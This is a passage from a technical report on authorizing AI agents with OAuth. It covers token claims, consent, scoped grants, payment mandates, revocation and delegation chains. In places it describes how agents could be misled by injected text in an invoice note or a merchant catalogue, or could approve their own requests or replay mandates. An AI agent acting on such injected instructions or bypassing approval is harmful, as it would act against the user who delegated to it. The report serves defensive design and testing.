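Microsoft's instructions on consent have not been consistent. Its *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* tells developers to send the user a consent link containing the individual agent's ID, and suggests the agent could post it in a chat. The rule against interactive consent is newer. Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-generated summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, dates it to August 2026. Developers who follow the older instructions should expect the AADSTS82014 error.

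### Auth0's layouts

Auth0, an identity service that belongs to Okta, lets a company link a registered client to an agent. Tokens issued to that client then identify the agent, though its position depends on how the client obtained the token:

| How the client gets the token | "sub" | "act" | "sub_profile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It logs in as itself | The agent | None | "ai_agent" |
| A user logs in through it | The user | The agent | "user" |
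| It exchanges a user's token | The user | The agent, with the original application nested inside | "user" |

In the second row, the agent appears in "act" without a token exchange or actor token. Auth0 can identify the calling agent because the company linked it to the client at registration. This is convenient if each client has one agent. If a platform runs 20 agents through one client registration, the registration alone doesn't identify which one is acting, and McGuinness forbids servers to derive "act" from it in that case.

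The first row can cause problems for existing services. Many assume that "sub" identifies a person, so they could mistake the agent's ID for an unfamiliar user. The "sub_profile" claim is meant to prevent this, but Auth0 includes it only for services that have opted in. Auth0 therefore advises companies to review how their services read "sub" before turning the feature on.

The nested entry in the third row is the application through which Alice signed in, such as the chat window in her browser. This doesn't seem to fit well with McGuinness's draft, which Auth0 says it has adopted. The draft treats an actor as a party that exercises the user's rights at the user's request, and it forbids a server from adding an "act" claim merely because the client and the user have different identifiers. A service that assumed the innermost entry was the first agent in the sequence would mistake the browser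 application for that agent.

Code written for Entra would not work with Auth0 unchanged. Entra's final request uses the JWT bearer grant, which Auth0 doesn't support for clients linked to agents. For background work, Entra also allows refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens without another login. Auth0 doesn't issue refresh tokens for this exchange, so Alice's overnight reminders would need another arrangement there.

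### Asking the user to approve a named agent

In a token exchange, the agent presents a token that Alice has already obtained, so she doesn't need to do anything further. WSO2 recommends this for bringing an agent into work that the user has authorized. But possession of Alice's token is weak evidence that she chose this agent, because the chat application could have passed the token to a different one without telling her.

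In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath (2025) of WSO2 proposed a way to ask Alice for approval. This Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, adds an agent to OAuth's ordinary login. The application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with the assistant's ID in an extra field, "requested_agent". The server checks that it recognises the assistant, then shows Alice the application, the assistant and the access requested. If she approves, the server issues a short-lived code linked to her, the application and the assistant.

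To exchange the code for an access token, the requester must also send a token that authenticates the assistant. The server compares the ID in that token with the one Alice approved and refuses the exchange if they differ. The resulting access token identifies Alice in "sub", the application in "azp" and the assistant in "act". A marketing agent that obtained the code couldn't use it, because its ID would not match.

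The first version's main purpose was explicit consent, but it made the consent screen optional by specifying only that the server "MAY" display it. It was also inconsistent about who requests the access token, assigning this to the agent in the overview and to the application in the detailed steps. If the application makes the request, it needs a copy of the agent's token, and the server can't be sure that the agent took part.

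Later versions renamed the fields "requested_actor" and "actor_token". Senarath and Dissanayaka also let a service start the process when an agent first tries to use it, so Alice would see the request when the assistant needed access. They posted the last version on 25 August 2025, and the draft expired on 26 February 2026 without progressing beyond an individual submission. A company can still build the consent screen, but other vendors' products are unlikely to recognise the draft's fields.

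### The OAuth Actor Profile

McGuinness's draft deals with a different problem, which is that vendors don't represent the agent in the same way. It requires the "act" claim to contain an issuer as well as an ID:

```
"act": {
  "sub":         "billing-assistant",
  "iss":         "company-login-service",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The issuer matters once tokens cross company boundaries, because a supplier could have its own "billing-assistant". The "sub_profile" field, which the draft recommends but doesn't require, indicates that the actor is an AI agent and not an ordinary service. McGuinness also insists that a client's ID must never be used in place of the agent's. Entra's use of "appid" doesn't meet that rule. This matters less within one company, because each Entra agent has its own client ID and the objection is strongest where several agents share one.

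The draft standardizes how tokens represent an agent but leaves each company to decide whether the assistant may act for Alice. Two authorization servers could both comply fully with the draft, and one could approve a request that the other denies.

McGuinness published the draft as an individual submission on 30 April 2026, so it has less standing than the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which a working group has adopted. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 unless he updates it. The names for types of actor come from another draft, *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026), which also needs renewal this autumn. Auth0 has already built on both, so its customers may have to change their services if the drafts change.

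### Testing what the server issues

To check that delegation works, a tester has to decode the token and then repeat the request with one part changed. A successful response isn't enough, because an impersonation token also gives access to the database. If the token is a reference that can't be decoded, the tester can use introspection, in which a service asks the authorization server for the token's details.

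| Request | Expected result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's token, the assistant as actor | A token that identifies both | The assistant is missing |
| Alice's token, an agent that may not act for her | A refusal | Any token |
| Ben's token, the assistant as actor | Ben and the assistant, if Ben may use it | Alice is still the user |
| Alice's token, no actor | A refusal, if the company allows only delegation | A token that identifies only Alice |
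| Both tokens, no client credentials | A refusal | Any token |

When the agent is swapped, it matters more that no token is issued than which error is returned. Jones and colleagues specify "invalid_request" where a token breaks policy, while McGuinness uses "actor_unauthorized" for an agent that is not allowed to act for this user. In Entra, the tester should try one agent from a different blueprint than the assistant's and one from the same blueprint. The audience check should stop the first. The second may get a token if it has inherited the necessary permission, and that token should contain the second agent's ID, not the assistant's.

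If the token still identifies Alice after the tester switches to Ben's login, the likely cause is the agent's own software. Agents often store tokens to avoid repeating the exchange. Microsoft's sample code, for instance, sets up a token cache in memory. An agent that stored tokens by service but not by user would give Ben Alice's token. The tester should therefore make both requests through the running agent, one soon after the other, as well as directly to the authorization server.

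How to test a request without an actor depends on the product. In Entra, the tester leaves out T1, and in Auth0, he uses a client that isn't linked to an agent. WSO2's server keeps an existing "act" claim when a request has no actor token, but Alice's login token doesn't contain one, so the resulting token would presumably identify only her. The standard permits that result, as does McGuinness's draft, since the client never requested delegation. A company that wants to prevent it has to block the request at the authorization server, because the invoice database can't detect impersonation.

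## Limiting what a grant covers and how long it lasts

A token that correctly identifies Alice and the assistant can still permit far more than she asked for. To send the 12 reminders, the assistant might request the scope "mail.send", which would let it send any text to any address, any number of times, until the token expires. If a note on an invoice misled the assistant into mailing the customer list to a stranger, the mail system would still accept the token.

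*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as "files.read" omits the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, a limit on calls, and an expiry when the task is done. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe the problem as a gap between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". If a bank asks a user to approve only the operator, it does not learn the amount or the recipient.

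The company could try to define narrower scopes, but there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose 12 invoices from Alice's 2,000, too many to register a scope for each.

### One service per token

The easiest thing to limit is where a token works. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point to resource indicators, an OAuth extension that lets the authorization server restrict a token to a particular audience.

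If the assistant used one token for both the mail system and the invoice database, the mail system could use that token to access the database, and so could anyone who read it in the mail system's logs. Separate tokens prevent this only if each service rejects tokens meant for another. A database that checks a token's signature and expiry time but ignores "aud", the field that names the intended service, would still accept the mail token.

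Restricting the audience does nothing about what the assistant can do once it reaches the mail system.

### Writing out the 12 reminders

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), another OAuth extension, lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured field called "authorization_details". Each entry has a "type", and the type determines which other fields the entry may contain. A company can define its own types. For the reminders, the assistant could replace the scope in its token exchange request with something like this, where the type and most of the fields are invented:

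```
audience              = mail-system
authorization_details = [{
  "type":            "payment_reminder",
  "actions":         ["send"],
  "invoices":        ["3018", "3022", "3041", "3057",
                      "3063", "3088", "3090", "3112",
                      "3125", "3131", "3149", "3160"],
  "recipient":       "billing_contact_on_file",
  "template":        "overdue_notice_v3",
  "attachments":     "none",
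  "max_per_invoice": 1,
  "not_after":       "2026-10-08T06:00:00Z"
}]
```

A second request, for the invoice database, would list the same 12 numbers with the action "read".

The "recipient" line probably prevents the most harm. The assistant never supplies an address, because the sending service looks it up in the company's customer records. A misled assistant could still send the reminders in the wrong order or not at all, but it couldn't use this token to write to a stranger.

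An ordinary mail server can't recognise a payment reminder, so the company has to put a service in front of it that can. Like the credential broker described earlier, this service would hold the mail credential, read the details in the token, fill in the template and keep count. It should reject any type it doesn't recognise, because treating the token as a general permission to send mail would leave the details with no effect. The standard also doesn't specify how much Alice may delegate. In Biometric Update, Vuppala leaves that decision to the organisation and its enforcement to the receiving system.

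However, the assistant can't list the 12 invoices until it has found them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, treats this as a general difficulty: an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user delegates authority, so the first grant has to allow some discovery while limiting what can follow. Here, the first token could permit a search that returns only the number, customer and due date of Alice's overdue invoices. The assistant would then use the results to request the narrower tokens.

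Sharma and colleagues think Rich Authorization Requests will not help much, because each call would still need its own permission and users would end up confirming every step. This seems too pessimistic for the reminders, since one entry covers all 12 emails and Alice can approve it once. Their objection is stronger when a value depends on something the agent learns later. If each reminder must include interest up to the day it goes out, nobody knows the amounts when Alice approves. The grant could contain a formula or a maximum, but the sending service would have to do the calculation itself or check the assistant's.

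### Tying approval to the operation on the screen

A precise request is of limited use if Alice approves one thing and the assistant does another. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-AI example in which two people approve a payment on a screen, but the file their company later transmits doesn't match what they saw. The white paper promotes a product from ChainIT, the writers' own company, but the remedy is standard. The system computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the complete transaction, and binds the approval to it. Any material change to the transaction produces a different digest.

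For the reminders, the approval page would fetch the 12 addresses, show them to Alice with the finished emails, and compute a digest of exactly what it displayed. Once she approved, the authorization server would put the digest in the token. The sending service would compute the digest again from the emails it was about to send and refuse to send them if the two digests differed. SUDP, a research design that Zhou and Zhang summarise, goes further by having a custodian hold the service credentials. The custodian checks the user's approval against a standardised description of the operation, then carries out the operation itself.

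The approval should also work only once. In Vuppala's design, the receiving system accepts a matching submission once, and the authority expires if nobody uses it. If the reply is lost and the agent retries the identical submission, the agent receives the original tracking number and no second request is created. The reminder service needs the same rule for each invoice, because an agent that gets no reply is likely to try again, and a customer who receives the same demand twice may well complain to Alice.

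Exact approval reduces flexibility somewhat. If the drafting agent corrects a typo after Alice has approved, the digest changes and she has to approve again. The company may prefer to have her approve the template and the limits, as in the request above, and accept that she won't see all of the final text.

### Payment mandates

Payments involve the same choice between approving an exact operation and approving limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, supports both. Its basic unit is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorized. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate, which shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

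When the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate. The user's approval there produces a pair of "closed" mandates for that purchase. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a payment mandate for one basket fails verification if it is used with another.

When the user will be away, she signs "open" mandates that set conditions for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms with a fingerprint or something similar. The agent's public key, included in her open mandates, ties them to that agent. When the price drops, the agent signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant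 and the provider of the payment credentials check the purchase against her conditions. A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase meets them can return the error "unresolved_constraint" and bring her back to approve the purchase directly.

A valid signature does not stop someone from using a mandate twice or in the wrong place. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes both failures. In a replay, an agent's retry loop submits the same mandate again before it expires, and the user pays twice. In a context-binding failure, a mandate intended for one merchant or task is used for another and still passes the signature check.

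Their fix adds a hash and a nonce to the mandate. The hash covers the task, agent, merchant and scope, and a verifier recomputes it from the actual request. The nonce is a one-time value that the verifier records and will not accept again. In their simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, while one with both additions stopped them all. A verifier with only the nonce missed redirected mandates, and one with only the hash missed repeated ones. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

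The scores of zero and 100% follow almost directly from the set-up, because the weaker verifier could not detect a repeat. The timing results are more informative, though they come from simulated traffic and a mock merchant.

Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, after that study, and added defences against replay. One defence seems weak because it relies on the shopping agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but a compromised agent can ignore this rule. Whoever verifies the mandates therefore also needs a record of the ones already used. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) makes that record a security requirement. The paper still counts replay among 48 threats to version 0.2 and scores it between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 10, just below its "high"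 band.

A mandate also covers only the purchase, not the access that comes with it. Zhu and Wang describe an agent with permission to spend $20 on a read-only cloud computer. The amount, order and receipt are all valid, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang would quarantine anything an agent acquires until a separate check establishes what the acquired item can do.

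### Letting a language model choose the scope

Alice isn't going to write "authorization_details" by hand. She will type a sentence, and something has to turn it into a list of permissions.

*CAPMAS* (2026) does this with a text encoder, a small model that maps requests and tool descriptions to points in the same mathematical space and picks the tools nearest to the request. On synthetic tasks from two datasets, ASTRA and XLAM, its best version chose exactly the right set of tools about 91% of the time. It took 17 milliseconds and selected at most 10 of 3,176 tools. Retraining it for new or changed services took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor.

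At that rate, a company with 1,000 requests a day would get about 90 wrong sets. The figure combines sets that lack a necessary tool with sets that include an unnecessary one. A missing tool stops the task, so somebody notices, but an extra permission causes no visible trouble until someone abuses it. This step also chooses only the tools, not the values the agent gives them, so it could correctly select "send mail" without restricting the recipients.

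PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, does restrict the values. Every server involved receives the user's task and has a language model translate it into the call that the server should expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

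The PAuth team tested the system on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 hostile calls with altered values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every hostile call. These results are impressive, but the team built the benchmark itself and assumed that every task was unambiguous. Even if the hostile calls had been a random sample of attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 0.5%. Every server would need access to a model to translate each task once, after which ordinary code does the checking. It would also see the text of the task, so the mail system would receive details of what Alice wanted from the invoice database.

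In both designs, a model makes part of the authorization decision. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about tokens whose scopes depend on a semantic match with the task. Cryptography can stop later steps from widening the scope, but a model may have chosen the original scope, and signing it doesn't ensure that the choice was a good one.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) keeps the model out of this decision. For each task in its experiments, people supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, and the service checked every request against it. A company could do this for recurring work such as payment reminders, but could hardly do it for every one-off task that 300 clerks come up with.

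A sensible compromise is for people to write the types and a model to fill in the values. Before the assistant reads any customer's notes, the model should fill them in from Alice's own words and the results of the limited search. Ordinary code then checks the result against her rights and the agent's ceiling, and she sees it before it takes effect. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar translation from natural language into structured permissions that people can review and audit, arguing that prompts alone are an incomplete way to limit an agent.

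### Consent as evidence

A record that "Alice approved" is only as reliable as the proof that a person responded and the record of what she saw. If the agent controls her logged-in browser, it may be able to click the approval button. Vuppala would accept a signed-in session for routine requests. For riskier ones, he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a login key kept on the user's own device). He would also have the record state what the user saw.

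A passkey proves that Alice was present, but not that the screen accurately showed what she was approving. Aviv and colleagues describe two cases in which a real person gives her approval but the screen misleads her. In one, the summary differs from the fields she signs. In the other, a hijacked screen shows her a decoy while her approval goes to a hidden mandate.

They also show how a user can sign a bad mandate even when the approval screen displays it accurately. The user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to flag any mandate that exceeds the request, but an update to its prompt lets it accept deviations that seem justified. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The approval screen presents the higher limit and the missing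 payee as part of checkout. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature in this example is valid. Aviv and colleagues propose that the screen show the exact maximum, state plainly that the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject any amount above the user's limit. Ordinary code would enforce the limit, so persuasive text from a merchant couldn't change it.

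How often people would approve such a request is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of tool calls and so turn on automatic approval, but they offer no user study supporting this. Their own design depends on users carefully reviewing every task before submitting it. The user's approval in the camera example is also an untested assumption.

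A company can measure how carefully clerks check approval screens by occasionally adding a wrong recipient, in a drill that sends nothing, and counting how many clerks notice. Clerks will probably read one screen with 12 names more carefully than 12 separate pop-ups, but that is worth testing too.

### Expiry and absent users

The token and the permission behind it can expire at different times. Alice's permission for the overnight reminders lasts until six in the morning. The company could issue one token for the whole night, but a copy of it would also work all night. It could instead issue short-lived tokens, such as the one-minute token in Jones and colleagues' example, and renew them until six.

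Renewing access without Alice requires a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say that a server typically won't issue one in a token exchange, but may do so when the client needs access after the original credential has expired and the user is no longer there. The refresh token is then the long-lived secret. It should stay in the agent's server software, where the language model can't read it, and it should only produce tokens that cover the same 12 reminders and expire by six. AP2 likewise recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

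The permission should also end when the work does. The reminder service counts the reminders it sends, so after the twelfth, the token authorizes nothing more, even if it doesn't expire for hours.

Delayed actions can get around these limits. Zhou and Zhang warn that an operation may outlast its approval, as when a message is still queued after the user has withdrawn permission. If the assistant handed over all 12 emails at six in the evening for later delivery, and the mail system checked the token only at that handover, neither expiry nor revocation would stop the last email. The mail system has to check the token again when it sends each email.

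### How long access survives revocation

Suppose Alice changes her mind and revokes the assistant's access. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A server may pass a revocation on from one to the other, but the standard doesn't make this a general property of the exchange. The result depends on two lengths of time:

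longest survival = R + L

L is the lifetime of each new token. R is how long the authorization server keeps accepting Alice's old token in exchanges after she revokes access, and it is zero if the server checks for revocation at every exchange.

Say the assistant sends a reminder every hour, starting at 18:00. Alice revokes access at 18:10, just after the assistant gets a new token. Her own login token expires at 19:05.

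| What the company's systems do | 1-minute tokens | 60-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization server refuses new exchanges | Access ends at 18:11; no more reminders | Access ends at 19:10; one more reminder |
| The authorization server still accepts Alice's login token | Access ends by 19:06; one more reminder | Access ends by 20:05; two more reminders |
| The server cancels the new token too, and the mail system checks with it before each email | Access ends at 18:10 | Access ends at 18:10 |

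Short tokens help much less if the server ignores the revocation, since the assistant can keep replacing them for nearly an hour. The server could limit the damage by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. Access in the second row would then end at 19:05 for both lifetimes. The damage would be worse if revoking Alice's login left a refresh token working, because the assistant could then send all 11 remaining reminders.

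The last row requires introspection, because a mail system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time cannot detect that the token has been revoked. Introspection adds one query per email, which is trivial here but could be a burden for a database that handles thousands of requests a second. One-minute tokens have drawbacks too, because an agent that works steadily needs 60 of them an hour and stops soon after the authorization server goes down. If the assistant has passed access on to other agents, those agents' tokens may need to be revoked separately.

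A narrow grant makes any delay in ending access less harmful. With the request written out above, an assistant that keeps access for an extra hour can send only reminders that Alice already approved, whereas with "mail.send" it could write to anyone.

### Checking the limits

A tester should start with a request that works and then change one thing at a time:

1. Present the mail token to the invoice database, which should refuse it.
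2. Request a reminder for a thirteenth invoice that Alice is allowed to read. If the email goes out, the service is checking her general rights and ignoring the grant.
3. Change the "type" to one that the reminder service doesn't know. It should refuse, not fall back to ordinary mail access.
4. Where approval covers exact emails, change one word or address after Alice approves. The service should refuse to send that email.
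5. Let a reminder go out but drop the reply, so that the assistant tries again. The customer should receive one email.
6. Have the assistant try to approve its own request through Alice's open browser session.
7. Remove the limit on recipients from the request. The approval screen should reject the request or tell Alice plainly that the limit is missing.
8. Revoke access halfway through the job and note the time of the last successful call. During this test, the assistant should keep trying its current token, Alice's old token and any refresh token, and the tester should leave at least one email waiting in the queue.

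## Passing authority from one agent to another

The assistant asks the drafting agent to write the 12 reminders. That agent reads the invoices and finds that three customers deny receiving their goods. The delivery records belong to a freight company, so the drafting agent asks that company's tracking agent to look up the three shipments. Three agents have now acted for Alice. The tracking agent's company has never dealt with her, but her employer has an account there that lets its finance staff see deliveries.

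The sequence from Alice through each agent to the delivery records is a delegation chain. The freight company has to decide whether to believe that Alice, a clerk it doesn't know, wanted this lookup, and Alice's employer has to make sure that no agent gained rights along the chain.

### The token at each hop

Token exchange can record the chain by nesting one "act" claim inside another. These are the relevant claims in the tokens that the three agents present, again invented:

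```
The assistant reads the invoices
  "iss": "company-login-service"
  "aud": "invoice-database"
  "sub": "alice"
  "act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" }

The drafting agent reads the invoices
  "iss": "company-login-service"
  "aud": "invoice-database"
  "sub": "alice"
  "act": { "sub": "drafting-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" } }

The tracking agent reads the delivery records
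  "iss": "freight-login-service"
  "aud": "delivery-records"
  "sub": "alice"
  "act": { "sub": "tracking-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "drafting-agent",
                    "act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" } } }
```

The outermost actor is making the request, and the most deeply nested one acted first. The drafting agent gets the second token by exchanging a token it received from the assistant, and the authorization server wraps the old "act" claim in a new one. Alice remains the subject throughout. A real version of the third token would also need an issuer for each actor, as in McGuinness's draft.

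Jones and colleagues allow a service to base access decisions only on a token's top-level claims and the current actor. It must treat the earlier actors nested in the token as information only. Suppose the security team suspends the billing assistant because it was hijacked by instructions in a customer's note. The drafting agent's token still lists "billing-assistant" as an earlier actor, but the token remains valid, and under this rule the invoice database can't refuse the request because of that entry.

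The rule does keep services simple. A database that had to check earlier actors would need a policy for chains nobody has anticipated, whereas the authorization server takes part in every exchange and can refuse to extend a chain. But the server makes that check only when it issues a token. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses the case where an upstream party later becomes less secure while a downstream agent's credential is still valid. It separates the maximum authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a problem with the assistant could restrict the drafting agent before anyone revokes its token.

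*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, describes two further gaps. The nested claims identify each actor but not the limits that applied to it, so the database can't check whether the drafting agent received more authority than the assistant had. The authorization server also writes the whole history by itself, so anyone who took over that server could add an agent that never took part.

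The draft's remedy is a new claim, "delegation_chain", with a record for each hop. The authorization server signs every record, and the delegating agent can sign it too. Because this is a top-level claim, a service may use it in access decisions without breaking the rule about nested actors. The draft requires services to check that the scope never grew from hop to hop, but it makes the scope field in each record optional. Without that field, the narrowing appears only in the intermediate tokens, which the final service never receives.

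### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a chain may reduce authority but never add to it. If Rₙ is the set of actions permitted at hop n, then:

Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, though the two may be equal. In the example:

| n | Party | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice | Read 2,000 invoices and correct them, send mail, look up her company's deliveries |
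| 1 | Assistant | Read 12 invoices, send 12 reminders, look up the 12 deliveries |
| 2 | Drafting agent | Read 12 invoices, look up the 12 deliveries |
| 3 | Tracking agent | Look up 3 deliveries |

The assistant's grant has to include, from the start, the right to look up deliveries. If it covered only invoices and mail, that right would be new authority, and somebody would have to ask Alice for it.

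*PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, formalizes the rule. Each grant carries a set of conditions C, and Sat(C) is the set of requests that meet them. The protocol's theorem guarantees that an accepted request meets the conditions of every grant in the chain, that no grant allows more than the one before it (Sat(Cₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(C₀)), and that no grant expires later than the one before it. It also guarantees that a named person, other than the agent receiving the first grant, approved exactly that grant's terms. This holds except with negligible probability, provided that the party signing the grants is honest. To imitate a fault in the signing software, the benchmark included 11 bad grants with valid signatures, and the verifier rejected them all.

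An agent that passes on only permissions it holds can still give the next agent too much, because the rule lets it pass on all of them. Someone therefore still has to choose the smaller set that the next agent needs. For example, the assistant could pass its permission to send 12 reminders to the drafting agent, which only has to write them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes this point with a retrieval agent that has to summarise documents and should not inherit the right to change them.

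Delegation can also multiply a limit on quantity. If an agent with a budget of $5 delegates $5 to each of ten others, no single delegation exceeds the original budget, but together the ten can spend $50. The same could happen with a limit of 12 emails, so the service that sends them has to keep one count for the whole grant, however many agents use it.

Comparing the sets can also be hard. It is easy to check whether "read 3 invoices" is narrower than "read 12 invoices", but Liu, Zhu and colleagues concede that the comparison may be impossible to compute for expressive policy languages, and they let a service rely on the authorization server's signature instead. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a prototype in which four parties handle a healthcare reimbursement. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. The remaining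 condition tested the delegation path on its own and showed that the prototype did not enforce any narrowing of the authority's meaning.

### Reissuing a token or narrowing it offline

A company can enforce attenuation by making every agent go back to the authorization server. The drafting agent submits the token it received, and the server compares the requested scope with that token's scope before issuing a new one. The token exchange standard allows a narrower scope but leaves the policy to each company. The delegation-chain draft requires checks that the new scope is a subset of the old one, that the old token permits further delegation, and that the receiving agent is still active.

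Transaction tokens, another central design, carry the original user's identity through the services within one company. An Internet-Draft adds fields for the agent and the person behind it. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that this draft defines no way to narrow authority, so a downstream service receives the same authority as the service that called it. He is describing a rival to his own protocol, but if he is right, transaction tokens preserve the user's identity without limiting the authority passed from one service to the next.

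The alternative is for the holder to narrow a credential without contacting anyone. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, do this with an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work backwards from the tag to the key. A service with the secret key K issues a token with the tag s₀. To restrict it, the assistant adds a condition and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

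s₀ = HMAC(K, token ID)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoices 3018 to 3160 only")

The assistant passes on the condition and s₁ but keeps s₀. The drafting agent can add conditions of its own in the same way. It can't remove the assistant's condition, because that would require s₀. The invoice database has K, so it can recompute the tags in order and check that the last one matches.

Any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one, because both require the key K. The risk is small if one database issues and checks its own tokens, but much larger if 20 services share the key. Donno and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in their prototype, which protected its record of inherited authority with a shared HMAC key. An intermediary with that key could change the authority and produce valid evidence for the change.

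Public-key signatures avoid this, because a service can check a signature without being able to create one. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses them in a token made of signed blocks. The first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block specifying the next agent, its narrower limits and the reason for the delegation. A verifier rejects any block that widens the limits set by an earlier one.

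| | Server reissues each token | Macaroon | Public-key chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call to a server per hop | Yes | No | No |
| Who could forge wider authority | The authorization server | Any service that can check the token | Whoever holds the first signer's key |
| If the authorization server is down | The chain can't grow | The chain can grow | The chain can grow |
| Revocation | The server refuses the next exchange | Expiry, unless the service checks a list | Expiry, unless the service checks a list |

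AIP's tokens grew by 340 to 380 bytes per delegation. Checking a token with five delegations took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash presents this low overhead as an advantage over designs that need a server, but a 20-millisecond call to an authorization server would also add less than 1% to the same task. He compared AIP with no authentication rather than with token exchange, so his figures don't show how much time offline narrowing saves.

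AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which repeated six attacks 100 times each. Ordinary signed JWTs rejected four of the six. One of the two they missed was a delegation with the reason left blank, a field that AIP itself requires. A compromised agent could presumably fill in a plausible reason.

Inside one company, reissuing tokens seems the better default. The company already runs the server, the delay is small compared with the time a language model takes, and the server can stop a chain from growing. Offline narrowing is more attractive when agents make many calls without using a model, or when they don't share a server. Ibrahim and Li propose a more centralized design, in which the authorization system checks a graph of all delegations on every request. Unlike a token, which is static once issued, the graph can be changed in time to affect the next request, but every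 service then depends on the graph being available and correct.

### Crossing into another company

The freight company's database accepts only tokens from the freight company's authorization server. OAuth identity chaining connects the two companies by combining a token exchange at one with a JWT bearer grant at the other. The delegation-chain draft adapts the method to agents:

1. The drafting agent sends its own company's authorization server an exchange request that specifies the freight company's server as the target.
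2. After checking the request, its company's server returns a signed grant, which is not yet an access token.
3. The drafting agent passes the grant to the tracking agent.
4. The tracking agent presents it to the freight company's server, which checks the signature and the chain, then issues a token for the delivery records.

The freight company's server can add, change or remove claims when it writes the new token. Identity chaining doesn't define the format of the copied claims, so it doesn't ensure that the new token will keep the nested actors. Names may also differ or change meaning between systems. The freight company may know Alice by a customer number, and "deliveries.read" could cover one customer's shipments in one system and every customer's in another.

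The delegation-chain draft would preserve the history, but it contradicts itself about the signatures. In one passage, services check each record with the key of the server that issued it, while in another, the receiving server re-signs all the earlier records. Under the second method, the delivery database could confirm only that its own server had signed the records of what happened at Alice's company.

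The draft also recommends asking the user for approval when a chain crosses into another company, unless an existing agreement covers that kind of delegation. Since Alice's reminders go out overnight, her employer would have to make that agreement beforehand or leave the three disputed invoices until morning.

The identity assertion grant, usually called ID-JAG, is a narrower use of the same pattern. An employer's login service issues a statement about an employee, and an outside application that trusts that service exchanges the statement for its own token. This suits software the employer has bought for its staff. It would help with the freight company only if that company had agreed to trust the employer's login service.

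*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) considers companies that have made no such agreement. Software can obtain another company's public key by looking up a published address, but somebody has to establish that the key belongs to that company. Once that initial connection is made, the companies can rely on it for later requests and for replacement keys.

Reece sets out ten requirements for a solution without proposing one. A service should be able to confirm from the credential alone that authority did not increase at any hop and that no intermediary replaced Alice with someone else. It should check both what the agent may do and what Alice is entitled to see. If her employer requires human approval for an action, later agents may tighten that requirement but must not be able to remove it. He argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service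 verify such a chain locally while also supporting revocation and audit across companies.

None of the relevant drafts was a finished standard at the date shown. Liu, Zhu and colleagues cite identity chaining and ID-JAG under names that the IETF reserves for drafts a working group has adopted. Their own draft and Reece's are individual submissions.

| Draft | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
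| OAuth identity chaining | Carries identity and authorization from one company's server to another's | Working-group draft, June 2026 |
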